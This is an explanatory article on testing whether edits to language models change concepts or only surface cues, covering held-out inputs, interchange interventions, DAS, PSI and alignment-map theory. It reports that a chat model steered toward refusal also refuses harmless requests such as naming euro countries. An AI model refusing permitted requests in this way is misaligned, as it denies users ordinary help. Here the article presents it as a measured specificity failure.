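# Using transfer to unseen inputs to test whether a model edit changed a concept

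## What does it mean for an edit to change a concept, and why test it on unseen inputs?

Model editing means changing a trained neural network directly, rather than retraining it from scratch, so that it answers or behaves differently. Researchers edit language models to correct outdated facts, delete dangerous knowledge or make the models refuse more requests. They tend to say that the edited model now believes something new or has become more cautious. But the immediate evidence is usually only that the model gives the wanted output on the inputs used to make the edit. It would also do so if the edit had only tied that output to a name or phrase those inputs share. To distinguish this from a change to the concept, researchers test the edited model on inputs that played no part in the edit.

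An edit is a deliberate change to a model's weights, or to its activations during a run, meant to change one thing the model represents. Weights are the numbers set by training, and they stay the same from one input to the next. Activations are the numbers the model computes for each input. A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector and passes these vectors through a series of layers. Each layer transforms the vectors, and the last one produces a probability for each possible next token.

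### A changed fact and an added direction

CounterFact, a widely used collection of false statements for testing edits, includes a request to change the mother tongue of the French film actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The statement is deliberately false because training would have taught the model that the answer is French, so if it later answers "English", the edit must be the reason.

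*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses this request to explain how the dominant family of methods works. The editor picks one weight matrix $W$ in the middle of the network and takes the activation $k$ that reaches it at the last token of the name, "Darrieux". The matrix turns $k$ into $Wk$, and the model then outputs "French". The editor uses gradient descent to find another vector, $m$, that would make the model output "English" if it replaced $Wk$. The editor then computes a small change $\Delta$ to the weights such that $(W+\Delta)k$ is close to $m$. A further term in the calculation keeps the matrix's output nearly unchanged on a sample of unrelated text.

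The other running example leaves the weights alone. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, took 100 ordinary instructions, one of them a request to explain dark matter, and followed each with typical openings of a refusal ("Sorry I can't") and of a compliant answer ("Sure! Let me"). All the combinations together made 10,000 contrasting pairs. They recorded the activations over those openings and extracted the direction along which the refusing and complying cases differ most. During a run they add this direction $v$, a steering vector, to the activation $h$ at chosen layers:

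$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. With the vector added, a small chat model refuses to write a story that romanticises suicide. It also refuses to name two countries that use the euro.

### Concepts and surface cues

Judging whether either edit changed a concept requires a definition of a concept. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) defines it as an internal variable whose value depends on a property of the input, $v = f(x)$, and which the model uses to produce its output, $y = g(x, v)$. For grammatical number, the word "key" or "keys" sets the variable, and the variable determines whether the model writes "is" or "are". The same variable must meet both conditions. Sutter and colleagues construct a pairing in which the subject's gender sets the variable and the variable determines the verb's number, so that "man" takes "is" and "woman" takes "are".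 A competent model of English represents gender and controls verb number, but there is no reason to expect it to have a variable that links the two.

According to Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, an internal state represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the state can get the property wrong. An edit like the one to Darrieux's mother tongue forces this kind of error. If the model has a variable for her mother tongue and the edit has set it to the wrong value, the model's outputs should go wrong consistently wherever they depend on her mother tongue.

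A surface cue is a word, template or format that appears with the concept in the inputs used to make the edit but is not the concept itself. For the fact, the obvious cue is the name, since an edit could make "English" more likely after "Darrieux" whatever the sentence is about. For refusal, a vector built from the words "Sorry I can't" may capture little more than an apologetic opening, and a vector built by contrasting refused harmful requests with answered harmless ones may capture the harmful topic. *ALTSTEER* (2026) reduces this second risk by taking the difference in average activation between harmful prompts the model refuses and harmful prompts it complies with. This largely removes the general topic from the vector but leaves any other difference between the two groups, such as indirect wording in the prompts the model complies with.

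Refusal is also a less tidy concept than a mother tongue. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares directions for eleven kinds of refusal and finds them distinct. Directions for refusals based on safety or content policy lie close together, while those for refusals because the model lacks an ability or the request is too vague lie further off. But steering with any of them produces much the same trade-off between refusing and refusing too much. The kinds of refusal therefore seem to share an output side but differ on the input side, so we can't infer from a refusal alone what the edited model now registers about the request. In the euro example, the steered model's excuse refers to its own capabilities, which a heightened sense of harm would be unlikely to produce. A vector added on every run has no input side, because the researcher switches it on. Lee and colleagues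 add an input side by hand, using a second vector to check the prompt and applying the refusal vector only when the prompt resembles, say, hate speech.

### Why the edit's own inputs cannot decide

Suppose that, in the inputs used for the edit, the cue is present exactly when the concept is. Then a model that responds to the cue and a model that responds to the concept give the same outputs on all of those inputs, so they also get the same scores. Adding more inputs of the same kind would not distinguish the two models.

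The standard weight edit invites this problem. As Liu and colleagues point out, its objective rewards the model for producing "English" after "Darrieux" and contains nothing about when to withhold it. They made the edit in two versions, once with the statement that her mother tongue is English and once with the statement that it is not, and then asked each edited model to complete both "is" and "is not". "English" came back in all four cases. The word "not" had made no visible difference, either when they made the edit or when they tested it. (A model that ignored "not" before any edit would behave the same way, so the result counts against the edit only to the extent that the original model handles negation.)

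An online post, *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, reduces the problem to a few binary variables. A network has two inputs, $X_1$ and $X_2$. The value of $X_1$ passes to an intermediate variable $X_3$ and then to the output $X_5$, while $X_2$ has no effect on the output. The data contain only two input pairs, (0,0) and (1,1). Suppose someone describes the network as a chain, $Y_1 \to Y_2 \to Y_3$, in which each variable copies the one before. They match $Y_1$ with $X_2$, which is the wrong input, $Y_2$ with $X_3$, and $Y_3$ with the output. We can check this description by running the network on an input, either as it is or while forcing the middle variable to a chosen value.

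| Input $(X_1, X_2)$ | Middle variable | Account predicts $(Y_1, Y_2, Y_3)$ | Network gives $(X_2, X_3, X_5)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | left alone | (0,0,0) | (0,0,0) |
| (1,1) | left alone | (1,1,1) | (1,1,1) |
| (0,0) | forced to 1 | (0,1,1) | (0,1,1) |
| (1,1) | forced to 0 | (1,0,0) | (1,0,0) |
| (1,0) | left alone | (0,0,0) | (0,1,1) |

The first four rows are all the checks that the data allow, and the account passes them even though it names the wrong cause. Only (1,0), where the two inputs differ, reveals the error. Rows three and four are interventions inside the network, so intervening there does not by itself remove the ambiguity. Forcing $X_2$ alone would remove it, but that amounts to supplying the missing input.

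The post criticises the formal theory in Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), *Causal Abstraction*, which defines when a simple algorithm counts as a faithful simplification of a network. In the comments, a reader generalises the example by arguing that for any account that fits a network on a finite set of inputs, one can build a second network that agrees on all of them but departs from the account on one more. The post's author accepts this and finds it unsurprising, since no finite check guarantees anything about new inputs without further assumptions. The author makes the stronger claim that the account is wrong about (0,0) and (1,1) as well, because $X_1$ produces the output there too, and that the failure on (1,0) only reveals the error.

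A commenter replies that explanations limited to a narrow range of inputs are still worth having. Networks do learn mechanisms that work on nearly all the inputs they receive but fail on contrived examples, and an explanation of such a mechanism can state its conditions, here $X_1 = X_2$. The author answers that adding the condition corrects the predictions but doesn't improve the explanation. Geiger, Harding and Icard take a position between the two. If the aim is to explain one fixed set of inputs and outputs, they find it hard to see what more anyone could demand than a causal account that fits, but that is almost never the aim. They imagine a child who can judge whether two pairs match when the pairs show shapes and faces. If the child fails when arrows replace the faces, we conclude that the child had in mind, at best, sameness within a limited domain.

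A claim about an edit can be limited to stated conditions. For example, "This edit makes the model say 'English' in sentences of this form" may be true, but it is a much smaller claim than that the model has a new belief about Darrieux. Supporting the larger claim requires testing the edit on inputs where the cue and the concept predict different outputs.

### Five degrees of novelty

Unseen inputs are inputs that the researchers did not use to make the edit. They can differ from the inputs that were used in several ways, and passing a test on them means little unless we know how they differ.

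1. **New sentence.** The whole is new and the parts are old: a familiar name in a familiar template, in a new combination or after different text. This rules out a response to one exact string and not much more.
2. **New name or entity.** Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, test methods for locating attributes such as a city's continent. In one of their settings they fit a method on half the cities and test it on others, with the same templates throughout. An edit to a single person's mother tongue should not spread to other people, so here the new name has to be another name for the same person. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) includes such aliases among its tests.
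3. **New template.** Huang and colleagues also do the reverse, keeping the cities and holding back templates. For Darrieux, *Knowledge Graph Enhanced Large Language Model Editing* (2024) reproduces CounterFact's reworded prompt, "Where Danielle Darrieux is from, people speak the language of", which avoids the phrase "mother tongue".
4. **New task format.** The model has to do something else with the content. Liu and colleagues ask whether it is true or false that her mother tongue is English. The right answer is now "true", so a bare link from "Darrieux" to "English" no longer supplies it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, go further: having taught a model that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, they ask it to write code for a smart oven.
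5. **New logical consequence.** The question concerns a different fact, which ought to change because the edited one did. In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026), replacing Biden with Trump as US president should also replace the First Lady.

The tests run roughly from near to far, but passing one does not imply passing the nearer ones. A method could handle every new city and still depend on the wording of the question, so Huang and colleagues have reason to keep names and templates in separate settings.

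Testing an edit's consequences requires deciding what follows from the edit. After the Darrieux edit, *SWEA* (2024) asks several edited copies of the language model GPT-J where she was born. One editing method produces the answer Oxford, another produces London, and a third still places her birth in France. An English mother tongue makes an English birthplace more likely but doesn't guarantee it, so it is hard to mark any of these answers simply right or wrong. Slocum and colleagues address this by writing a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the implanted fact is true. If the implanted fact is that gravity follows an inverse cube law, the description can specify whether the length of the year also changes.

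### Inputs on which nothing should change

Every test of spread needs to be paired with a test of specificity, the degree to which an edit leaves unchanged what it should leave unchanged. Otherwise, an edit that made the model answer "English" to every question about language would pass, because it would get the reworded prompt right. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023) describes specificity as the absence of unintended side effects. *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (2023) treats "locality" as a synonym for specificity, and equates "generality" with success on paraphrases and "reliability" with efficacy, meaning success on the edit's own input. An edit that changes the president should leave the country's capital and currency unchanged. In the refusal example, the euro question is a clear failure of specificity.

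The choice of these inputs matters as much as the choice of the others. CounterFact checks the Darrieux edit by asking about other native speakers of French, such as Montesquieu. Those prompts never mention Darrieux, so an edit that had merely linked "English" to her name would pass them. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues added the cue by placing the edited statement before each prompt, then measured how often the model still rated the correct answer above the edited one. Adding the statement lowered this share from 83 to 63 per cent in the unedited GPT-J, so the statement distracts the model even without an edit. After an edit with ROME, a standard method that changes a single layer, the share fell from 79 to 33 per cent. In their simplest example, a model edited to place the Louvre in Rome completes "Obama was born in" with "Rome" once the prompt has mentioned the Louvre. These prompts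 correspond to (1,0) in the puzzle, where the cue is present and the concept is absent.

Specificity alone is not enough to show that an edit changed a concept either, because an edit with no effect also leaves unrelated behavior unchanged. *Precise Localization of Memories* therefore discounts locality scores where the edit rarely succeeded. Huang and colleagues combine specificity and the edit's success in one score. They replace part of the model's internal state for Paris with its value for Tokyo. "Paris is in the continent of" should now lead to "Asia", and "People in Paris speak" should still lead to "French". The score averages the success rates on the two kinds of prompt, so a replacement with no effect still scores about one half.

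Researchers run tests of this sort in three areas of work. In studies of interchange interventions, they copy an internal state from one input's run into another's and check whether the output changes as a hypothesised algorithm predicts. In ripple-effect tests, they edit one fact and query the model about others that should change with it. In generalisation checks on safety interventions, they test a steering vector or a safety-trained model on requests, formats and situations unlike those used to produce it.

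## How does an interchange intervention test an activation edit?

An interchange intervention is itself an edit to a model's activations. The researcher runs the model on a source input and records its internal state at some location, then runs it on a base input and replaces all or part of the state there with the corresponding recorded values. Huang and colleagues prefer copied values for finding out what a state normally does because the model does reach them, whereas a steering vector may push activations to values that no input would produce. Copying also gives the researcher a prediction to check. If the copied part holds a particular variable, the model should answer as if that variable had its source value and everything else had stayed the same.

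### An algorithm, a network and a map between them

The theory of causal abstraction makes this requirement exact. It compares a network with a short algorithm that someone suspects the network carries out. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues illustrate it with a task about two pairs of objects, where the answer is "true" if both pairs are equal or both are unequal: $(x_1=x_2)=(x_3=x_4)$. The obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables, $L$ for the left pair and $R$ for the right:

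$$L=[x_1=x_2],\qquad R=[x_3=x_4],\qquad \text{answer}=[L=R]$$

A network could also pass the first object forward unchanged and do all the comparing in the final step. It would give the same answers, so testing the answers alone could not distinguish the two algorithms. They differ only in what happens when someone changes an intermediate variable.

An alignment map says which part of the network's state corresponds to $L$, which part corresponds to $R$, and which values of each part count as true or false. Under that map, the algorithm is an abstraction of the network if

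$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(N_i))=\mathrm{Run}(A_{\omega(i)})$$

for every intervention $i$ on the network $N$ that the map covers. Here $\omega(i)$ is the matching intervention on the algorithm $A$, and $\tau$ translates the network's state into the algorithm's variables. Changing the network and then translating the result must give the same thing as translating the change and making it in the algorithm.

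The map can only assign "true" or "false" to states that some input produces, so researchers check the equation with interchange interventions. With one of three shapes in each of four positions, there are 81 inputs and 6,561 pairs of base and source, so they can test every pair. A language model has too many possible inputs for that, so they test a sample of pairs.

### One swap, step by step

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, by Geiger and colleagues, includes a small network wired by hand to carry out the two-variable algorithm on inputs of 0 and 1. Its first layer holds four numbers: $x_1-x_2$, $x_2-x_1$, $x_3-x_4$ and $x_4-x_3$, with zero in place of any negative value. The first two are both 0 if the left pair is equal, and otherwise one of them is 1, so the map assigns them to $L$. The last two go to $R$ in the same way. If $a$ is the sum of the first two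 numbers and $b$ the sum of the last two, the later layers in effect compute

$$y=|a-b|-0.99\,(a+b)$$

and the network answers "true" when $y$ is zero or below.

1. Run the base (1,1,0,1). The left pair is equal and the right pair is not. The first layer holds (0,0,0,1), $y$ is 0.01, and the answer is "false".
2. Run the source (1,0,1,1). Now the left pair is unequal and the right pair equal. The first layer holds (1,0,0,0), $y$ is again 0.01, and the answer is again "false".
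3. Run the base once more, but replace the first two numbers in the layer with the source's. The layer now holds (1,0,0,1).
4. Let the later layers finish. Both $a$ and $b$ are 1, so $y$ is −1.98 and the answer is "true".
5. Make the same change in the algorithm. With $L$ set to false and $R$ still false, the two match, and the algorithm also answers "true".

The pair is informative because each input produces "false" by itself. The output would still be "false" if the swap had no effect, or if it carried over everything about the source. To get "true", the network has to combine the left variable of one input with the right variable of the other.

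Most pairs are less demanding. There are sixteen kinds of pair, based on the values of $L$ and $R$ in the base and source. In eight of them, $L$ is the same in both inputs, so the algorithm predicts the base's own answer and a swap with no effect passes. In eight, including some of the same ones, $R$ is the same in both inputs, so the algorithm predicts the source's answer and whole-state patching, which copies the entire state, passes. The prediction differs from both answers only in the four kinds where both variables differ.

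If a task has only two answers, any disturbance that flips the output will also look like a success on those four kinds of pair. Addition is a stricter test because it has many possible answers. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses the base 17 + 25, where the units carry a one, and the source 30 + 47, where they don't. The unedited answers are 42 and 77. If the swap changes only the carry, the model should answer 32, which it is unlikely to produce by accident.

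### Interchange intervention accuracy and its floor

Researchers summarise many such swaps as interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA. For a set $D$ of base and source pairs,

$$\mathrm{IIA}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D}\mathbf{1}\big[N_{b\leftarrow s}(b)=A_{b\leftarrow s}(b)\big]$$

where $N_{b\leftarrow s}$ is the network with the swap made, $A_{b\leftarrow s}$ is the algorithm with the corresponding variable swapped, and the bracket counts 1 when their answers agree. If base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA is just ordinary accuracy.

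For the equality task, chance is 50 per cent when the two answers are equally common, but it depends on how the researcher picks the pairs. If the researcher drew each object at random from a large set, almost every pair would be unequal, $L$ would be false in nearly every base and source, and a swap with no effect would score close to 100 per cent. Mueller and colleagues warn that naive sampling can leave out the crucial cases.

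*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) measured the floor directly by swapping a randomly chosen subspace. The floor was 33 per cent for the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question and 26 per cent for the carry in addition. It can be much higher. In one task, the model must complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary", and the variable is the identity of the repeated name. Changing that variable never changes the predicted answer, so an edit that does nothing scores 100 per cent. MIB instead scores this task by the gap between the model's preferences for the two names. An IIA of 60 per cent may therefore be a good result or no result at all, depending on the floor.

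### Learning which part to swap

In a trained network, researchers don't know in advance which numbers to copy, and the variable may not sit in any particular group of neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show this with a network of two neurons that should answer "true" only when both its inputs are 1. The neurons hold the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and the network answers "true" when their sum exceeds 1.8. The neurons hold −0.34 and 0.94 for the base (0,1), and 0.60 and 1.28 for the source (1,1). If the first neuron stood for the first input, copying its value from the source into the base should produce "true", but the sum is only 1.54, so the answer stays "false". Rotating both states back by 20 degrees, swapping the first coordinate and rotating forward again does produce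 "true", because the network holds the variable in a direction that runs across both neurons.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such directions. It looks for an orthogonal matrix, which rotates the state into new coordinates, such that the first $k$ coordinates hold the variable. If $P$ is the matrix whose columns are those $k$ directions, and $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the base and source states, the swap is

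$$h'=h_b+PP^\top(h_s-h_b)$$

The product $PP^\top$ keeps only the part of the difference that lies in the chosen subspace, so $h'$ agrees with the source inside the subspace and with the base outside it. The network's own weights stay fixed. For each training pair, the algorithm supplies the answer $y^*$ that the swap ought to give, and gradient descent adjusts $P$ to reduce the cross-entropy loss

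$$\mathcal{L}(P)=-\sum_{(b,s)}\log p_N\big(y^*\mid b,\;h_b\to h'\big)$$

which is small when the patched network gives the right answers high probability. The researcher still chooses the layer and the number of directions, though a later version of the method, in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns the number as well.

Geiger and colleagues trained a three-layer network on the equality task, then built 640,000 pairs to fit the rotation and 19,200 to test it. In the first layer of a network with 16 neurons per layer, DAS reached an IIA of 100 per cent for the two-variable algorithm, which uses both $L$ and $R$. A search over groups of whole neurons reached at most 60 per cent. For the rival algorithm that carries the first object along, DAS never got above 55 per cent, which is close to chance. Both algorithms solve the task equally well, so ordinary accuracy can't distinguish them.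 By the third layer, the score for the two-variable algorithm had fallen to about 50 per cent, presumably because the network had already merged the two comparisons into an answer.

The published scores, including the 100 per cent, are the best of three runs and were measured on the training pairs. A rotation of 16 numbers has far too few adjustable parameters to memorise 640,000 pairs, so the 100 per cent would probably hold on unseen inputs, but the published scores don't show this. Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, defines IIA more strictly, as accuracy on interventions held out from training.

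A second experiment in the same paper shows that a perfect score can leave it unclear what a state represents. It used BERT, an early language model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another when they differ by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a subspace that passed every swap test for whether the first word entails the second. Geiger and colleagues then searched inside that subspace and found that it split almost perfectly into two parts, one for the identity of each word, with an IIA of up to 98 per cent. It therefore stored the two words rather than the relation between them. The same search inside the equality network's subspace scored 51 per cent, so that network seems to store the relation. Editing the BERT subspace would change the stored words, and could also change anything else that depends on them.

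### What the benchmarks hold out

Benchmarks make comparisons between methods fair by fixing the pairs and holding some out. RAVEL, a dataset by Huang and colleagues, sets aside a quarter of its names or templates for tuning and another quarter for the final test. Besides cities, it covers Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Its score averages two success rates, one for changing the target attribute and one for leaving the others unchanged.

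Plain DAS trains only for changing the target attribute. Huang and colleagues added a second loss term that penalises changes to the other attributes, and called the result multi-task DAS. On Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, it had the highest average of the two scores, 60.1 per cent on new names and 65.6 on new templates, against 56.5 and 57.3 for plain DAS. A swap with no effect gets 50 per cent, so multi-task DAS was only 10 to 16 points better than leaving the model alone. Whole-state patching, which copies everything, was worse than leaving the model alone, at about 40 per cent.

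Some of this shortfall may come from the model rather than the methods. None of the five supervised methods that Huang and colleagues tried could change a city's country without also changing its language, or its latitude without its longitude, although language and continent could be separated. If a model stores two attributes together, no edit at that location can change only one of them, so a poor specificity score accurately reflects how the model stores them.

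*CausalGym* (2024) applies the same style of test to linguistic behaviour, such as how an earlier negative licenses words like "any". DAS did very well there too. The benchmark also adapts control tasks to interventions, so researchers train each method on an arbitrary pairing of inputs and outputs that the model would not be expected to represent. A method's score on this control task reflects its own flexibility, so a high score on the real task is weaker evidence about the model if the control score is also high.

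MIB adds a hidden test set. Entrants upload their alignment, and the organisers run it on inputs the entrants have never seen. For the sentences about Mary and John, the hidden set uses names and objects that appear nowhere in the public data. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), which reports on a public competition using the benchmark, lists 34,400 training examples for addition but only 110 for the simple multiple-choice questions, which have 50 examples in each of the two test sets. Mueller and colleagues exclude any pair of inputs if the unedited model answers either one wrongly, so the scores describe only how models reach correct answers.

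MIB's multiple-choice pairs are designed to tell apart two variables that usually go together, the position of the correct option and its letter. In an example from Muratore and Mathis, the base is a question about the colour of coconuts, with options labelled X, C, P and A. The second option is correct, so the model answers "C". The source has options labelled K, B, Q and D, and the fourth is correct. The model should answer "A", the base's fourth label, if the swap moves the position, or "D" if it moves the letter.

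Among the methods Mueller and colleagues tried, DAS was the best overall. Features from sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many components without using concept labels, did no better than ordinary neurons. In the competition, one team improved on the earlier scores with low-dimensional and non-linear maps. Muratore and Mathis use only linear maps, because success with a non-linear map is weaker evidence, since a flexible enough map can pass the test even on a random network.

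### Interventions without labelled pairs

To use DAS, a researcher has to write down the whole algorithm before studying the model, then run it on every training pair to get the right answer. Muratore and Mathis point out that IIA uses only the answer the algorithm gives after the swap. With their method, Programmable Semantic Interventions (PSI), the researcher only has to provide a list of the answers the variable can lead to and a rule for how a swap should change the answer.

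For the coconut question, the list is the prompt's four labels in order. Suppose the model gives "C" a probability of 0.70 and each of the others 0.05. Dividing by their sum, 0.85, gives (0.06, 0.82, 0.06, 0.06), which Muratore and Mathis call the model's reading of the position. After a swap, the base's reading should match the source's. Training randomly pairs prompts and adjusts a linear subspace, using the same swap formula as DAS, until the patched model's reading is close to the source's. This doesn't require the correct answer for the pair.

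The table gives IIA in per cent at the best layer of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. The figures for whole-state patching and DAS are the published MIB baselines.

| Variable | Random subspace | Whole state | DAS | PSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer letter, science questions | 27 | 100 | 94 | 98 |
| Answer position, science questions | 33 | 74 | 88 | 89 |
| Answer position, simple questions | 33 | 77 | 93 | 92 |
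| Carry in addition | 26 | 35 | 35 | 46 |
| City's continent (RAVEL) | 62 | 62 | 85 | 80 |
| City's country (RAVEL) | 51 | 57 | 67 | 60 |
| City's language (RAVEL) | 55 | 56 | 70 | 64 |

The perfect score for whole-state patching in the first row is expected. The variable there is the answer itself, so the prediction is always the source's answer, and copying the whole state late in the network is bound to produce it. The position rows are more informative, and both learned methods clearly beat whole-state patching in them. PSI scores slightly higher than DAS, partly because it was trained longer and on more data. When Muratore and Mathis gave both methods the same training budget at one layer, DAS scored 91.7 and PSI scored between 89 and 92, depending on the version.

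The methods score worst on the carry, which could mean that they fail to find the variable or that the model doesn't add by carrying. Part of the low score comes from how the test is scored. At one layer, PSI's score rose from 46 to 71 when Muratore and Mathis checked only which of two sums the patched model ranked higher, the one with the carry or the one without. The swap often changes the carry, but the model then outputs a third number.

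Reading the target from the model helps when the model is wrong. Muratore and Mathis examined 111 pairs of ordinary science questions in which Gemma had answered the source question incorrectly. After the swap, the patched model repeated the incorrect source answer in 86 per cent of pairs with PSI and 72 per cent with a subspace trained on the correct answers. A state can represent something wrongly, and a method trained only on correct answers is less suited to finding such a state. The main results in the table still use correct answers, but only to filter out training questions the model gets wrong. Removing this filter lowered the score on Gemma by less than a point.

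PSI can also do without a source input. Muratore and Mathis train a second matrix, $G$, which turns the difference between the requested reading and the current one into an edit inside the same subspace:

$$h'=h_b+P\,G\,\big[\ell(\text{requested})-\ell(\text{current})\big]$$

where $\ell$ converts probabilities to log-odds. If the model already gives the requested reading, the edit is zero. This makes it a kind of steering, but one that depends on the input and stays within a subspace that has passed the interchange test. On held-out questions, where each request named the position the model should treat as correct, Gemma gave the requested answer 94.8 per cent of the time. For the carry in addition the figure was 63.7, while copying from the most suitable real source gave 50.8, about chance.

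The 94.8 per cent is strong evidence that the subspace controls the output, but weaker evidence that it holds the concept. Muratore and Mathis attached the same kind of controller to other subspaces of the same size. A DAS subspace reached 81.7 per cent, and a random one reached 34.2. The leading principal components, which are the directions in which the activations vary most, reached 83.9, although they were chosen without any hypothesis about position. So controlling the output through a subspace does not show that the subspace holds the variable. Muratore and Mathis caution that an intervention can change the output through a pathway unrelated to the variable it targets. In their hardest multiple-choice pairs, the learned subspaces also produced the predicted letter more often than copying the entire state did, which needs explaining too.

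The held-out questions are new sentences in a familiar format. To test a change of format, Muratore and Mathis froze subspaces trained with the original capital letters and relabelled the options. With lowercase letters in both inputs, every learned subspace moved the position correctly in 100 per cent of pairs. With digits in the source only, success was between 92 and 96 per cent. With digits in the base, it fell to between 45 and 49 per cent, against a floor of about 32, even though the unedited model answers 95 per cent of digit-labelled questions correctly. The subspace captures the position well from a digit-labelled question, but the model must be relying partly on something else when it has to answer with a digit.

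## Does the result survive new names and new settings?

Muratore and Mathis take their reason for allowing only linear maps from Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), who proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that an unrestricted map can make any algorithm fit almost any network. Sutter's team then fitted flexible maps to trained networks and to networks with random weights. These maps kept working on new sentences, but on new names they worked for a trained network and not for a random one.

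### A map that can match any algorithm

Let $\phi$ be an alignment map that re-expresses a layer's state in new coordinates and can be undone. To swap a variable $V$, the researcher re-expresses the base and source states, takes $V$'s coordinates from the source and the rest from the base, and converts back:

$$h'=\phi^{-1}\big(\phi(h_s)_V,\ \phi(h_b)_{\text{rest}}\big)$$

If $\phi$ is a rotation, this is the swap that DAS uses. The theorem allows $\phi$ to be any reversible function. For any algorithm and any network that meet five assumptions, some such $\phi$ makes every interchange intervention give the answer that the algorithm predicts.

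The two most important assumptions are input-injectivity and output-surjectivity. Input-injectivity means that two different inputs never produce the same state at any layer, so one could in principle recover the whole input from the state. Output-surjectivity means that at every layer, for each possible answer, some state would make the rest of the network give that answer. The other three assumptions are that the possible inputs can be listed, as all texts can, that the network is large enough to give each variable its own place, and that the network solves the task. None of the five requires the network to compute the algorithm's variables.

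The proof constructs $\phi$ as a kind of look-up table:

1. For states that ordinary inputs produce, $\phi$ encodes the identity of the whole input in every single coordinate. Injectivity makes this possible.
2. A swap between two different inputs then gives a mixture of coordinates that no single input produces. The mixture still identifies both inputs, so it also determines the answer that the algorithm predicts.
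3. Nothing so far fixes where $\phi^{-1}$ should send this mixture. The proof sends it to a state that makes the network give the predicted answer, and surjectivity guarantees that there is one.

All the reasoning takes place in the map, and the network only has to be able to output each answer. Sutter and colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting. They add that the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data, or that a learned map would work on unseen inputs.

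Requiring $\phi$ to be linear rules out this construction. But there is growing evidence that networks encode some features non-linearly, and a linear map could miss those. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma: once we drop the requirement of linearity, we have no principled way to decide how complex a map may be. (Linearity is not a complete safeguard either, since Sutter and colleagues show in *Parasite Features* that linear maps can also pass by spurious routes.)

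Sutter and colleagues showed in small networks how much the choice of map matters. They trained each network to carry out one of two algorithms for the same logical task, so they knew which algorithm was correct. At the layer where they had built in the correct algorithm, it got a perfect score with linear maps, while the other scored about 65 or 75 per cent, depending on which algorithm was correct. With non-linear maps, both scored close to 100 per cent.

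On the equality task, the algorithm that carries the first object forward scored only about 50 per cent, even with a learned non-linear map. After training on 1.28 million pairs, the score was still below 55 per cent on those same pairs. When Sutter and colleagues cut the training set to 1,000 pairs, the map fitted more than 99 per cent of them. The map had enough capacity to memorise a small set but not to learn the function that the theorem describes.

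### New sentences, then new names

The language-model experiment uses sentences like those about Mary and John. For example, one sentence introduces Juana and then Kristi, and ends with "Kristi gave it to", so the answer is "Juana". The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver was introduced first or second, and it outputs the other person's name. If the giver in the source sentence was introduced first, the swap should change the answer from "Juana" to "Kristi". Sutter and colleagues count only the two names as possible answers, so random guessing would be right half the time.

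They used four Pythia models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters, both with random weights and after training. They trained each map on a million interventions in two passes and let it move half of the coordinates in a middle layer. The linear map was an orthogonal matrix, as in DAS. The non-linear map was an invertible neural network with up to eight layers.

No sentence appeared in both the training and test sets, so the test inputs were unseen. The non-linear map reached an IIA of 100 per cent on the random networks of all four sizes, although a random network can't do the task. It also aligned the algorithm with the trained 31-million and 70-million models, which never learned the task, though less accurately than with their random versions. The 410-million model starts to learn the task around training step 3,000, but the eight-layer map scored nearly 100 per cent at every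 checkpoint, including earlier ones. The linear map's score rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy and came close to 100 per cent only at the end of training.

The test sentences were new, but they reused names from training. In an appendix, Sutter and colleagues repeated the test on the 410-million-parameter model with no names shared between training and testing. They could no longer find an alignment for the random network, even with complex maps. For the trained network, the non-linear map still scored 100 per cent and the linear map did reasonably well. In the main text, they mention only that the map fails to generalise to new names, which could suggest that it fails on both networks.

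A likely explanation is that the map can learn about each name separately. From a million examples, it can learn how a random network's state differs when Kristi is the giver, and which states make that network output "Kristi". This doesn't help with a new name, because random weights process each name in an unrelated way. If the trained network represents the giver's position in the same way for every name, the map can learn that representation once and apply it to new names.

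Both tests would count as held-out evaluation, but only the one with new names distinguished a network that can do the task from one that can't. Even with many new sentences, a test that uses familiar names can't detect a map that has memorised those names.

Sutter and colleagues ran the name split only on the 410-million model, so we don't know what would happen with the trained 31-million and 70-million models, which fail the task but can be aligned when the names are familiar. If the alignment also held for new names, these models might be representing the giver's position without using it to answer, or the map might have learned a rule general enough to do the task itself. The same question applies to the larger model's checkpoints from before step 3,000.

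Failure to find an alignment is also ambiguous. When Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment with familiar names on five other training runs of the 410-million-parameter model, they found no good alignment for one trained model, even though it had learned the task. They suspect they had not trained the map well enough.

### The same problem with probes

This problem is older than interchange interventions. Researchers used to rely heavily on probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a property of the input, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. A probe could score well because the activations encode the property in a usable form, or because the probe had learned the property from its training labels.

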